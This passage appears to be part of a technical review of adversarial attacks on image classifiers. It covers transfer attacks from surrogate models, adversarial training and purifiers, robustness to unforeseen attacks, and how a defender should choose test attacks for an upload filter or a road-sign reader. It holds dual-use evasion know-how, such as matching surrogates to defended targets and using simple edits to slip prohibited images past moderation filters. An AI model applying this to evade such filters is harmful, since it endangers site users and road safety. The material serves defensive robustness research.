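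When men made up a fifth of the target's training pictures, TI-FGSM could make the target misclassify men regardless of the class balance in the surrogate's data, but making it misclassify women was very hard. A site's filter may have the same weakness if its owner trained it on few prohibited pictures and many harmless ones.

The evidence on data sources is weaker. The researchers compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction and found a statistically significant difference on one task. The direction can therefore matter, but the comparison doesn't measure how much an attacker loses by training the surrogate on images from a different source than the target's.

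Earlier work by Ambra Demontis and others suggested that attacks transfer better from simple surrogates, but Alecci and colleagues did not find this. They cite a 2022 study of commercial cloud vision services by Yuhao Mao and others, which also found that simple surrogates are not necessarily better and that no architecture is best for every target.

### A black square against a gradient attack

The same experiment included six manipulations that need no model: blur, random noise, greyscale, inversion, scattered black and white pixels, and a black square placed at random near the middle of the picture. All but the square also appeared in the 2026 audit of moderation services. Each task had 336 comparisons of a simple manipulation with one of the seven computed attacks. The simple manipulation did better in 79 of them for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women,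 or between 24% and 30%. These cases were concentrated where the architectures differed.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the seven computed attacks. One of them, Square Attack, normally queries its target but here could query only the surrogate. The most effective simple manipulation, the black square, also altered the pictures the most. TI-FGSM generally beat all six. Still, an attacker who can't match the target's architecture may do as well with a black square as with several well-known gradient attacks.

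### Adversarially trained targets

In a larger version of the experiment, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, used the same 13 manipulations on targets with nine kinds of adversarial training as well as on ordinary ones. They ran 129,600 tests, which the paper rounds to "over 130k". They measured the benefit of training by how much it reduced an attack's success rate:

$$\text{mitigation} = \frac{\text{success before} - \text{success after}}{\text{success before}}$$

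Training that lowers an attack's success rate from 80% to 20% therefore has a mitigation of 75%. The most effective method generated new adversarial images during training and gradually increased $\varepsilon$. Its mitigation was often above 60% against attacks that fooled the ordinary model on more than 60% of images.

In 20.53% of the tests, though, adversarial training made the attack more successful. In 73% of these cases, the attack had fooled the ordinary model on at most a fifth of the pictures. When an attack's success rate is low, even a small rise can give a large negative mitigation. A rise from 2% to 3%, for example, is a mitigation of −50%. When adversarial training backfired against attacks with success rates above 80%, the average mitigation was only −2.7%.

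Marchiori and colleagues say that training backfired most often when both the architecture and the class balance differed. These cases made up 32.0% of all failures with the same data source and 28.7% with different sources. But the two conditions also contain half of all the surrogate and target pairs, since there are more ways to mismatch than to match. If we adjust for this and assume that the 20.53% applies to the same tests, training backfired in roughly 12% of cases where the architecture matched and 25% where it differed. The data source made almost no difference.

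The attackers in this experiment had one important handicap: all their surrogates had ordinary training, even when the target was adversarially trained.

### Twenty-three attacks and nine defences

An evaluation by Zhao and colleagues shows how much this handicap can matter. They tested 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255 and a ResNet50 surrogate. The targets included ordinary networks and nine defences. One defence, DiffPure, is a purifier that adds noise to each picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, which is intended to remove the attack as well.

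The table shows the share of pictures each target misclassified. The first row gives the errors without any attack, which the paper's success rates include.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | Vision transformer | DiffPure | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 22.2% |
| PGD | 43.6% | 79.6% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 22.1% |
| DI (random resizing and padding) | 69.8% | 99.0% | 36.9% | 16.1% | 22.9% |
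| CDA (a generator produces the changes) | 97.8% | 99.2% | 82.1% | 62.0% | 26.0% |
| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 66.0% | 77.7% | 73.3% | 69.4% | 62.0% |

The adversarially trained network misclassifies 22.2% of the pictures without an attack, so PGD's reported "success rate" of 22.1% means that it did not raise the error rate. Nearly all the other attacks had almost as little effect. RFA, which used an adversarially trained surrogate, raised the error rate to 62.0%. Tests with only ordinary surrogates would have made this network look almost immune.

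Simple processing of the picture before classification, such as reducing the number of colours, gave almost no protection. Each of the 23 attacks caused errors on at least 77% of pictures against all three such defences.

Under the same $L_\infty$ limit, the transfer attacks made more noticeable changes than plain PGD by most of the five measures of visibility. CDA, the strongest on several targets, made almost the same change to different pictures, which caused one network to label nearly all of them "harp". A site could probably detect the attack by noticing a sudden rise in images with that label.

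### Matching the surrogate's robustness to the target's

Djilani and colleagues tested a smaller limit, 4/255, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. With ordinary surrogates, LGV, a strong transfer attack, fooled an undefended ResNet50 on 90% of pictures. They then tried the attacks on adversarially trained targets, including Swin-L, a large transformer that was among the most robust networks on RobustBench. The table compares attackers with different kinds of access:

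| Attack | What the attacker uses | Success on adversarially trained ResNet50 | Success on Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The target's weights | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | The target's scores | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | The target's predicted class | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| BASES | Ten surrogates and some queries | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| LGV | One surrogate | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| MI-FGSM | One surrogate | 1.68% | 0.56% |

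The adversarially trained ResNet50 withstood LGV on 97% of pictures, but AutoAttack found permitted changes that fooled it on 44%. For a large share of pictures, then, LGV failed because its surrogate led it to the wrong changes.

The researchers then replaced the ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones. Against Swin-L, the success rate of GHOST, another transfer attack, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, and that of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Some of the gain for BASES may come from a similar training recipe, since one of its new surrogates was a smaller Swin network from the same team. The effect seems more general, though, because across 1,000 images the gradients of adversarially trained targets were more similar to those of adversarially trained surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

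The robust surrogates did worse against an undefended ResNet50, by 35 points on average. BASES, for example, fell from 81.08% to 17.94%. This disadvantage may hold only for small changes to the image. In Zhao's tests at 16/255, RFA did about as well as plain PGD on DenseNet121 and far better on the vision transformer. An attacker who does not know whether the target is defended could prepare one image with each kind of surrogate and submit both.

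Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a fair guide to robustness against attackers with less access to the model, but they found an exception. The second-ranked defence in their comparison combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It did worse than much older and simpler defences against several transfer attacks, probably because the attackers' surrogates resembled the ordinary network.

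### Defences that fail together

If robust models have similar gradients, an attack on one defended system may also work on others of the same type. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this for purifiers and for adversarially trained classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Their main tests limit changes to 4/255 and give the attacker a single surrogate and no queries. They chose this small limit because a large change can damage a picture so much that many models fail on it for unrelated reasons. Among ordinary classifiers, the best transfer attack they compared had an average success rate of 71.9% at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong class at 4/255, it averaged 0.3%.

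As the surrogate purifier, the attacker used a fast diffusion model that cleans a picture in three steps, few enough to compute gradients through. The attack was plain PGD, with each gradient averaged over five random runs of the purifier. The resulting images were tested against a target protected by each of eight other purifiers, which included blurring and JPEG compression as well as diffusion. They fooled the target on 58% to 96% of pictures, depending on the purifier, with an average of 79.5%. The paper's headline average is 80.4% because it also includes a target with no purifier. PGD aimed at the classifier alone averaged about 16% against the same eight purifiers.

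However, only the purifier was unknown to this attacker, because the surrogate and all the targets used the same ResNet-50 classifier. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier cannot explain the result by itself, because attacks built on a surrogate with a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of pictures, compared with 63.6% for the diffusion surrogate. This shows that the choice of purifier matters, but an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse. The success rates also include errors that purification causes without an attack, on 2% to 13% of pictures depending on the purifier.

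The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits adversarially trained classifiers less well. Attacks transferred from one such classifier to another succeeded on 5.8% of pictures on average, while white-box attacks on the same four classifiers succeeded on 14% to 42%. Plain PGD did as well as an attack designed to transfer (5.9%), which supports the claim that the models themselves have something in common.

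The researchers did not test whether attacks transfer between different types of defence. Zhao's table suggests that they can, at least at 16/255, since 69.4% of the images made with RFA's adversarially trained surrogate fooled DiffPure. An owner who switches at random between several purifiers so that an attacker cannot prepare for all of them may therefore gain little.

### Kinds of access that few attacks are designed for

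Suya and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much information each query returns, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. They treat the availability of pretrained models separately, because an attacker with few images may still be able to download a good surrogate.

The attacks cluster in a few of the resulting combinations. Researchers have largely neglected one combination, in which a service returns scores only for its top few classes. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to this case and improved on the best previous result, but their attack still did worse than attacks that use only the predicted class. An attacker with the top scores can always ignore them and use a method that needs only the class. The weak result therefore reflects immature methods and is not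 evidence that returning a few scores is safe.

Another of their examples is a model that runs on the attacker's own device inside an encrypted enclave. The attacker cannot read the weights but can query the model without limit and without anyone noticing, so neither a ban nor a rate limit helps.

They also question how researchers compare transfer attacks. Most papers allow each attack the same number of steps, although a step of one attack may take much longer than a step of another. A real attacker has limited time, and some attacks succeed notably more often when they can use all of it.

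### What a failed transfer attack is evidence of

When transfer attacks rarely succeed, the owner of a classifier can run a white-box attack under the same limit to tell whether the target is resistant or the surrogate is poor. Wang and colleagues divide the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. For one adversarially trained ResNet-50, transfer attacks from another robust network succeeded on 7.4% of pictures and white-box attacks on 32.2%, a ratio of 0.23. If both rates are close to zero, the target is probably resistant, provided that the white-box search was thorough. If only the transfer rate is low, the classifier has weaknesses that attacks from this surrogate did not exploit, but attacks from a better one may.

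An outsider testing a product cannot calculate this ratio, but can still check whether the images fool models that were not used to build the surrogate, including adversarially trained ones. If the images fool none of those models, their failure on the product is little evidence that it is robust. The sticker tests on commercial cars passed part of this check, because the rebuilt attacks worked well on the models they were designed for.

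A failed transfer attack is better evidence when the owner has a specific attacker in mind. If that attacker cannot query the system and has no better surrogate than the tester had, the test result approximates what the attacker can achieve, even if a white-box attack would succeed easily. The surrogates should include ordinary and adversarially trained models, as well as any public network from which the owner built the classifier. The owner also has to repeat the test when somebody publishes a closer surrogate.

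A low success rate can be enough for an attacker with many pictures. If a transfer attack works on 3% of pictures and the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits 50 different pictures has a 78% chance of getting at least one past the classifier.

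## Whether robustness to one family carries over to another

Nobody can train a classifier on every possible manipulation, so anyone who hardens one against some attacks has to hope it resists others too. Gilmer and colleagues found that a network trained against small pixel changes misread digits with a line drawn across them. It is unclear how general such failures are, but *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that in at least one simple setting, a classifier that resists one attack cannot also resist another.

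### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

Their setting has two classes, +1 and −1, and $d + 1$ measurements of each example. The measurement $x_0$ is strong, because it equals the class with probability $p_0$ and the opposite class otherwise. The other $d$ are weak. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak measurement is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all $d$ can be very reliable.

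Suppose there are 10,000 weak measurements and $\eta$ is 0.02. Their sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.04 can shift every weak measurement to the other class's mean, which lowers accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ is safe from this attacker, because a change of 0.04 cannot turn +1 into −1.

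An $L_1$ limit, which caps the total size of the changes, has the opposite effect. With a limit of 2, the attacker can change $x_0$ from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak measurements by only 2.

Using both kinds of measurement does not help. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's average error rate under these two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The $L_\infty$ attacker can make the weak measurements of a class +1 example look like class −1, and the $L_1$ attacker can flip $x_0$ in a class −1 example. Both attacks produce the same combination of measurements, and the classifier can give it only one label.

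Robustness to rotations conflicts with robustness to $L_\infty$ changes in nearly the same way. If the measurements are pixels on a grid, a small rotation or shift can move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the other pixels. A classifier that ignores all $N$ positions must rely on the weak pixels, which an $L_\infty$ attacker controls. The error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50% minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

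Photographs are far more complicated than these simple distributions, and Tramèr and Boneh say that results from the distributions may not apply to real data. They therefore also measured the trade-off on trained networks.

### The cost of training on two attacks

In joint training, the program runs every attack on each training picture and trains on whichever result gives the highest loss. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255, an $L_1$ limit of 2000/255 (about 7.8), and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives union accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under both attacks in the column:

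| Network trained against | $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ | $L_\infty$ and rotation with shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $L_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| $L_1$ only | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation with shift only | – | 0.0% |
| Both attacks in the column | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Ceiling if there were no trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The ceiling for joint training is the lower of the two accuracies that separate networks reach when each faces only the attack it trained on. Joint training came within about 5 points of it. A network trained on one attack usually had little robustness to the other. The one exception was the $L_1$-trained network, which still classified 53.4% of pictures correctly under $L_\infty$ changes. The $L_\infty$-trained network was much less robust to $L_1$ changes.

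The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so they may have memorised examples because they lacked features that resist both attacks. For the norm limits, their union accuracy (61.1%) was close to their average accuracy over the two attacks (64.1%), so they classified mostly the same pictures correctly under each attack.

An attacker can also mix the two manipulations, for example by using up to half the permitted rotation and shift together with half the permitted pixel change. This lowered the jointly trained network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A network with good union accuracy can therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who combines families.

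### Resistance that came from a weak search

On MNIST, a network trained against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3 also seemed to resist $L_1$ and $L_2$ changes when tested with gradient-based attacks. Attacks that used only the predicted class broke it, reducing its accuracy under $L_2$ changes to 11.3%.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the illusory robustness to the network's first layer, which had learned to output zero for any pixel below a threshold. Most pixels in MNIST are black. An $L_\infty$ attacker cannot push a black pixel over the threshold, but an $L_2$ attacker can, because the limit allows a large change to a few pixels. However, the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD cannot use it to find the attack. Joint training on all three norms had the same problem, and union accuracy was only about 50%. A tester who finds that robustness has carried over to a new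 attack should therefore repeat the test with a gradient-free attack.

### Scoring a defence on attacks it has not seen

Pairwise experiments do not reveal how a defence will handle a manipulation that its designer never considered. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark for this, with attacks that designers are supposed to keep out of training. They compare each network with one that trained on the attack in question. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score is

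$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_k \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the network's accuracy and ATA is the best accuracy that a standard network reached after adversarial training on $A$ itself. A score near 100 means that the defence does about as well as one designed with knowledge of the attack.

Whether robustness appears to carry over can depend heavily on the range of attack strengths tested. A network trained against $L_2$ changes seemed to withstand small warps but failed on larger ones. Kang and colleagues set the weakest strength where a network trained on the attack still did about as well as on clean pictures. They set the strongest where such a network's accuracy fell below 25% or the pictures confused people.

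The overall score, mUAR, averages UAR over $L_1$ changes, warping, changes to JPEG's internal coding, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. These are results for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with limits in units of 1/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against $L_\infty$ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
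| $L_\infty$, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$ (16) and $L_2$ (4,800) together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Moderate $L_\infty$ training tripled the score on unseen attacks, so some robustness carries over. Raising the training limit from 4 to 16 then improved the score against $L_\infty$ from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average over the unseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which announced an earlier version of the work, reported that increasing $L_\infty$ training also first helped and then harmed robustness to $L_1$. Training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice as much computation as training on $L_2$ alone and gained 0.2 points.

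### Nineteen attacks outside the norm limits

A 2023 revision of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, replaced most of the benchmark. It supplies nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, which all work in the same way. A function $A$ makes the altered picture from the original and a list of adjustable numbers $\delta$:

$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The limit applies to $\delta$, not to the pixels. In the snow attack, for example, $\delta$ holds the brightness of each snowflake. Every attack function is differentiable, so PGD can search for the worst $\delta$ with little more computation than it needs to search for pixel changes.

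Kaufmann and colleagues chose eight core attacks for their diversity and for being effective against networks of all sizes. They left the other eleven, which include blur, fog, polka dots and grey prison bars, for designers to use when tuning a defence. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high limit. The main score, UA2, is the plain average of accuracy under the eight core attacks at the medium limit:

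$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A)$$

Human raters chose each picture's class from a list to check that the attacked pictures still showed their objects. The majority vote of four raters was correct on 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest for the glitch attack, at 80.2%, and raters marked 16% of those pictures as too corrupted or ambiguous.

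The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, with $L_\infty$ training (8/255) and with $L_2$ training (limit 5), and for DINOv2, a large transformer that had no adversarial training:

| Attack | What it does | Ordinary | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Alters the picture's compressed coding | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| Elastic | Warps the picture smoothly | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 42.6% |
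| Wood | Overlays concentric rings | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Glitch | Greys the picture and shifts colours in bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 46.2% |
| Pixel | Averages colours within blocks | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Gabor | Covers parts with striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 29.9% |
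| UA2 | Average of the eight | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 27.7% |

Norm-bounded training helped most against manipulations that spread fairly faint changes across the image, and hardly at all against polygons and Gabor noise, which add conspicuous content. Average accuracy can also obscure a complete failure against one attack. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest figure in a column, so it is at most 0.3% for the $L_2$-trained network.

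DINOv2's lead may be overstated. Under PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255, it classified 15.3% of images correctly, and quadrupling the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 made little difference, which suggests the search was getting stuck. Two of AutoAttack's attacks reduced accuracy to 0.0% at every limit. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so a better search might lower DINOv2's 27.7% too. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested CLIP but report its score only in a chart.

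All these figures assume white-box access. In one comparison, gradient search brought UA2 down to 7.2%, while 1,000 random tries per picture left it at 74.1%. Someone with a photo editor but no access to the model is therefore much less of a threat with these manipulations than the table implies. Rotation is an exception, because random tries beat gradient search there.

Defences can also rank in the opposite order when the distortions are random rather than found by search. On random distortions, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the $L_2$-trained one 43.2%, but with the search they scored 1.6% and 13.9%.

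### Which training methods did well

Kaufmann and colleagues compared several methods on a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Adding PixMix, which randomly alters the training images, to $L_\infty$ training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to train on to resist several norms at once, reached a UA2 of 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for the better of two norm-trained networks. $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ training on a generated dataset a thousand times larger than CIFAR-10 reached 51.2% and 51.5%, with clean accuracy above 92%.

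In both versions of the paper, $L_2$ training protects a ResNet-50 on ImageNet or its subset better against unseen attacks than $L_\infty$ training does. This advantage disappeared with the large generated dataset, so it may not hold generally. The versions differ more on the value of training against several attacks. In the earlier experiments, combining $L_\infty$ with $L_2$ gave almost no gain, and combining $L_\infty$ with $L_1$ did worse than $L_1$ alone. The gain from Meta Noise Generation suggests that how attacks are combined matters, though it comes from a different dataset.

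The revised paper also gives more credit to ordinary progress in computer vision. In the earlier version, the best network without adversarial training had an mUAR of 23.2, less than half that of $L_2$ training. In the revision, DINOv2 scores higher than adversarially trained transformers and convolutional networks. The scores in the two versions are on different scales, and their averages have only four attacks in common.

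### A bound on the loss from unseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, looked for a quantity that would predict how much robustness carries over. Suppose a defender trains against a set of changes $S$, and the attacker uses a larger set $T$ that contains $S$. Split the network into a part $h$, which turns the picture into internal features, and a part $g$, which turns the features into class scores. The variation of $h$ over a set is how far apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

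$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2$$

Write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the network's average worst-case loss on each set. Then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho \, \sigma \, V(h, T)$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the class scores can change as the features move, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The argument is short. The worst picture in $S$ and the worst picture in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features are at most the variation apart, and the loss cannot differ by more than that distance allows. If the variation is 0.3, $\sigma$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 1, the unseen attacks can add at most 0.6 to the average loss.

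The defender does not know the attack $T$, so cannot compute the variation over it. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, which uses the variation over the known attack $S$ to set an upper limit on the variation over $T$. The limit falls to zero as the variation over $S$ does. If such a function exists, a defender who reduces the variation over $S$ also lowers the limit for $T$.

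Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for norm limits when the features are a linear function of the image and the weights meet a further condition. None exists in general if the defender trains only on unaltered images, because the variation over a single image is always zero. For neural networks they have only measurements, which do not include rotations or patches. Across 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each training norm, a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to bound the variation over larger or different norm limits. They also warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

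The remedy they propose is variation regularisation. It adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss, equal to a weight $\lambda$ times the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of a picture. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Trained against | $\lambda$ | Clean | Training attack | Warping | Recolouring | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
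| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| $L_2$, 0.5 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| $L_2$, 0.5 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 67.3% | 11.8% |

A picture counts in the warping and recolouring columns only if the network also withstands the training attack on it, and the last column adds larger $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes. The penalty helped most against warping, which the theory does not cover for networks like these. It lowered the $L_\infty$-trained network's clean accuracy by ten points. Even with the penalty, fewer than one picture in seven was still classified correctly under all the attacks.

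Recolouring images with Laidlaw and Feizi's colour function caused no measurable extra errors in the $L_\infty$-trained network. However, one of their combined attacks broke an adversarially trained classifier, so this protection holds only when the attacker uses recolouring alone.

### Training against what people would not notice

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced perceptual adversarial training in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) as another way to defend against unseen attacks. It replaces pixel distance with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images, and trains on the worst changes within an LPIPS limit. They argue that the changes within this limit closely approximate those people cannot see, so a network trained this way should resist many attacks at once.

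In tests by Dai and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained this way had a union accuracy of 27.8% against $L_\infty$, $L_2$, warping and recolouring, with 71.6% clean accuracy. Adding variation regularisation raised union accuracy only to 28.8%. When training used half the LPIPS limit, the regularisation raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gain came mainly from better accuracy under warping, while accuracy under $L_\infty$ changes fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

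Dai and colleagues object to calling these attacks unforeseen, since the LPIPS limit already contains a large part of them. The benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues is a harder test, because its attacks insert polygons, snow and rings that people notice at once. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training scored 26.2%, slightly above the best $L_2$-trained network at 25.0%. Perceptual training with variation regularisation scored 29.5%.

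### Training on many families, or adding them later

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including norm-bounded changes, spatial transformations and colour changes. Average robustness had improved over time, but against the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. The strongest settings may partly explain this second result, since almost any classifier fails if an attack is strong enough.

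Much of the recent work still trains against attacks under several norms but not against other families. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, claims the best union accuracy so far for a small CIFAR-10 network under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. A good result on these norms is weak evidence of robustness to rotation or stickers.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers many more attacks, 21 in total. It fine-tunes a network on one type of attack for three epochs (passes through the training data) and measures how robustness to each type changes. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural-looking corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded changes. Across all pairs, the losses outweighed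 the gains. Some of the losses may come from training on one attack after another, which can make a network lose what it learned earlier even if the attacks don't conflict.

An owner who has to respond to new attacks faces that problem. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a company that deploys a model trained against norm-bounded changes and later reads about a new spatial attack. The company needs to update the model before attackers exploit the weakness, without losing the protection it already has. The paper proposes a defence for this sequence that adds a regularisation term to the training. This setting is closer to the spam filter's repeated rounds than a benchmark that tests one finished model is, but the defence helps only against attacks that somebody has noticed.

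### Results by pair of families

The evidence is very uneven, because most experiments start from norm-bounded training. The table sorts the results by what the network trained on and what it then faced:

| Trained against | Tested against | Does robustness carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded changes | Recolouring alone | Almost fully on CIFAR-10 |
| $L_1$ changes | $L_\infty$ changes | Largely |
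| $L_\infty$ changes | $L_1$ changes | Slightly, and heavy training can do harm |
| Norm-bounded changes | Warping | Hardly on CIFAR-10, partly on larger pictures |
| Norm-bounded changes | Rotation and shift | Hardly |
| Norm-bounded changes | Added snow or rings | Partly |
| Norm-bounded changes | Added polygons or Gabor noise | Hardly |
| Norm-bounded changes | Coloured rectangles | No, with a possible harm |
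| Rotation and shift | $L_\infty$ changes | No |
| Most semantic attacks | Norm-bounded changes | Tends to do harm |

Dai and colleagues tested warping on larger images, using ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their $L_\infty$-trained network withstood its training attack on 49.6% of images, and both that attack and warping on 34.3%. The corresponding figure for both attacks was 1.3% for an $L_2$-trained network, so the choice of norm can matter more than image size.

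The entry for rectangles comes from Yang and colleagues, who could fool an adversarially trained network by covering far less of the image than ordinary networks required. The network's denoising layers, rather than its adversarial training, may have made it easier to fool.

There is much less evidence about pairs of families that don't include norm-bounded changes. Saxena and colleagues found that training on masked signs greatly improved certified accuracy against patches. Training on removal helped against addition in this case, but only because the defence itself covers the patch with a mask. Tramèr and Boneh, Kang's group, Kaufmann's group and Dai's group did not train on opaque patches and then test on rotation, or the reverse, and their main comparisons also leave out greyscale and inversion. A classifier owner who worries about both stickers and rotated uploads has to measure robustness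 to each directly.

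## Choosing the attacks a defender should test against

A classifier's owner can run only a limited number of tests. The choice should follow from what an attacker would do, and the attacks that come with the testing software may be a poor match. One workable procedure has seven steps:

1. State what has to survive the attack, such as content that viewers can still recognise or a face that does not alarm the guards.
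2. List the manipulations that leave it intact, going through removal, addition and whole-image transformations in turn.
3. Rank them by cost and by the access they need. An edit that takes seconds and no knowledge of the model comes before one that needs gradients.
4. Run at least one strong search for every family that contains a plausible attack.
5. Combine manipulations from different families, because a network can withstand each one separately and still fail on a mixture.
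6. Add unaltered images that are hard to classify, since an attacker may simply look for one the classifier gets wrong.
7. Keep some manipulations out of training, to estimate how the classifier will cope with a method nobody thought of.

A held-back attack can give a fair estimate of how the classifier handles unforeseen attacks only once. If the defender changes the classifier in response to a poor result, the next score on that attack is no longer a fair estimate.

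### An upload filter

Suppose a site uses a classifier to block prohibited pictures. An uploader trying to evade it has to keep the content recognisable, but controls the whole file and can alter it in obvious ways. The uploader learns only whether the picture appears on the site, and may lose their account after a failed attempt.

The easiest manipulations are those available in any photo editor, such as inverting, rotating, mirroring or cropping the picture, or adding a border. Transfer attacks are the next easiest, especially if the site built its filter on a public network. An attack that uses the filter's own gradients is the hardest of the three, because the attacker would have to steal the weights. The owner should still run one to find out whether transfer attacks fail because the filter is robust or because the surrogate model is a poor match for it.

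The owner can search the simple edits almost exhaustively. The grid used by Engstrom and colleagues has 775 combinations of rotation and shift. Applying each with and without inversion, and with and without mirroring, gives 3,100 versions of a picture. For 1,000 prohibited pictures, that makes 3.1 million classifications, which take less than an hour at 1,000 a second. The result is the classifier's accuracy against an uploader who already knows which version will get through. For an uploader with three accounts to lose, the owner should also report how often at least one of three random versions gets through.

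This test should include only prohibited pictures, because the uploader gains nothing from having a harmless one blocked. A filter that blocked everything would then score 100%, so the owner also has to report how many harmless pictures the filter blocks.

### A road-sign reader

Someone who wants a car to misread a sign has to alter the sign or the scene around it. A vandal who wants to cause a crash can remove the sign, so the carmaker has to test how the whole car behaves without it. An attacker who wants the alteration to stay up for weeks needs a sign that still looks normal to drivers and road workers.

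A defender of a road sign classifier can leave out color inversion, because the attacker would have to repaint the sign. The defender can also leave out faint patterns over the whole image, because an attacker at the roadside can't control every pixel. The remaining attacks to test are covers, stickers, paint and projected light.

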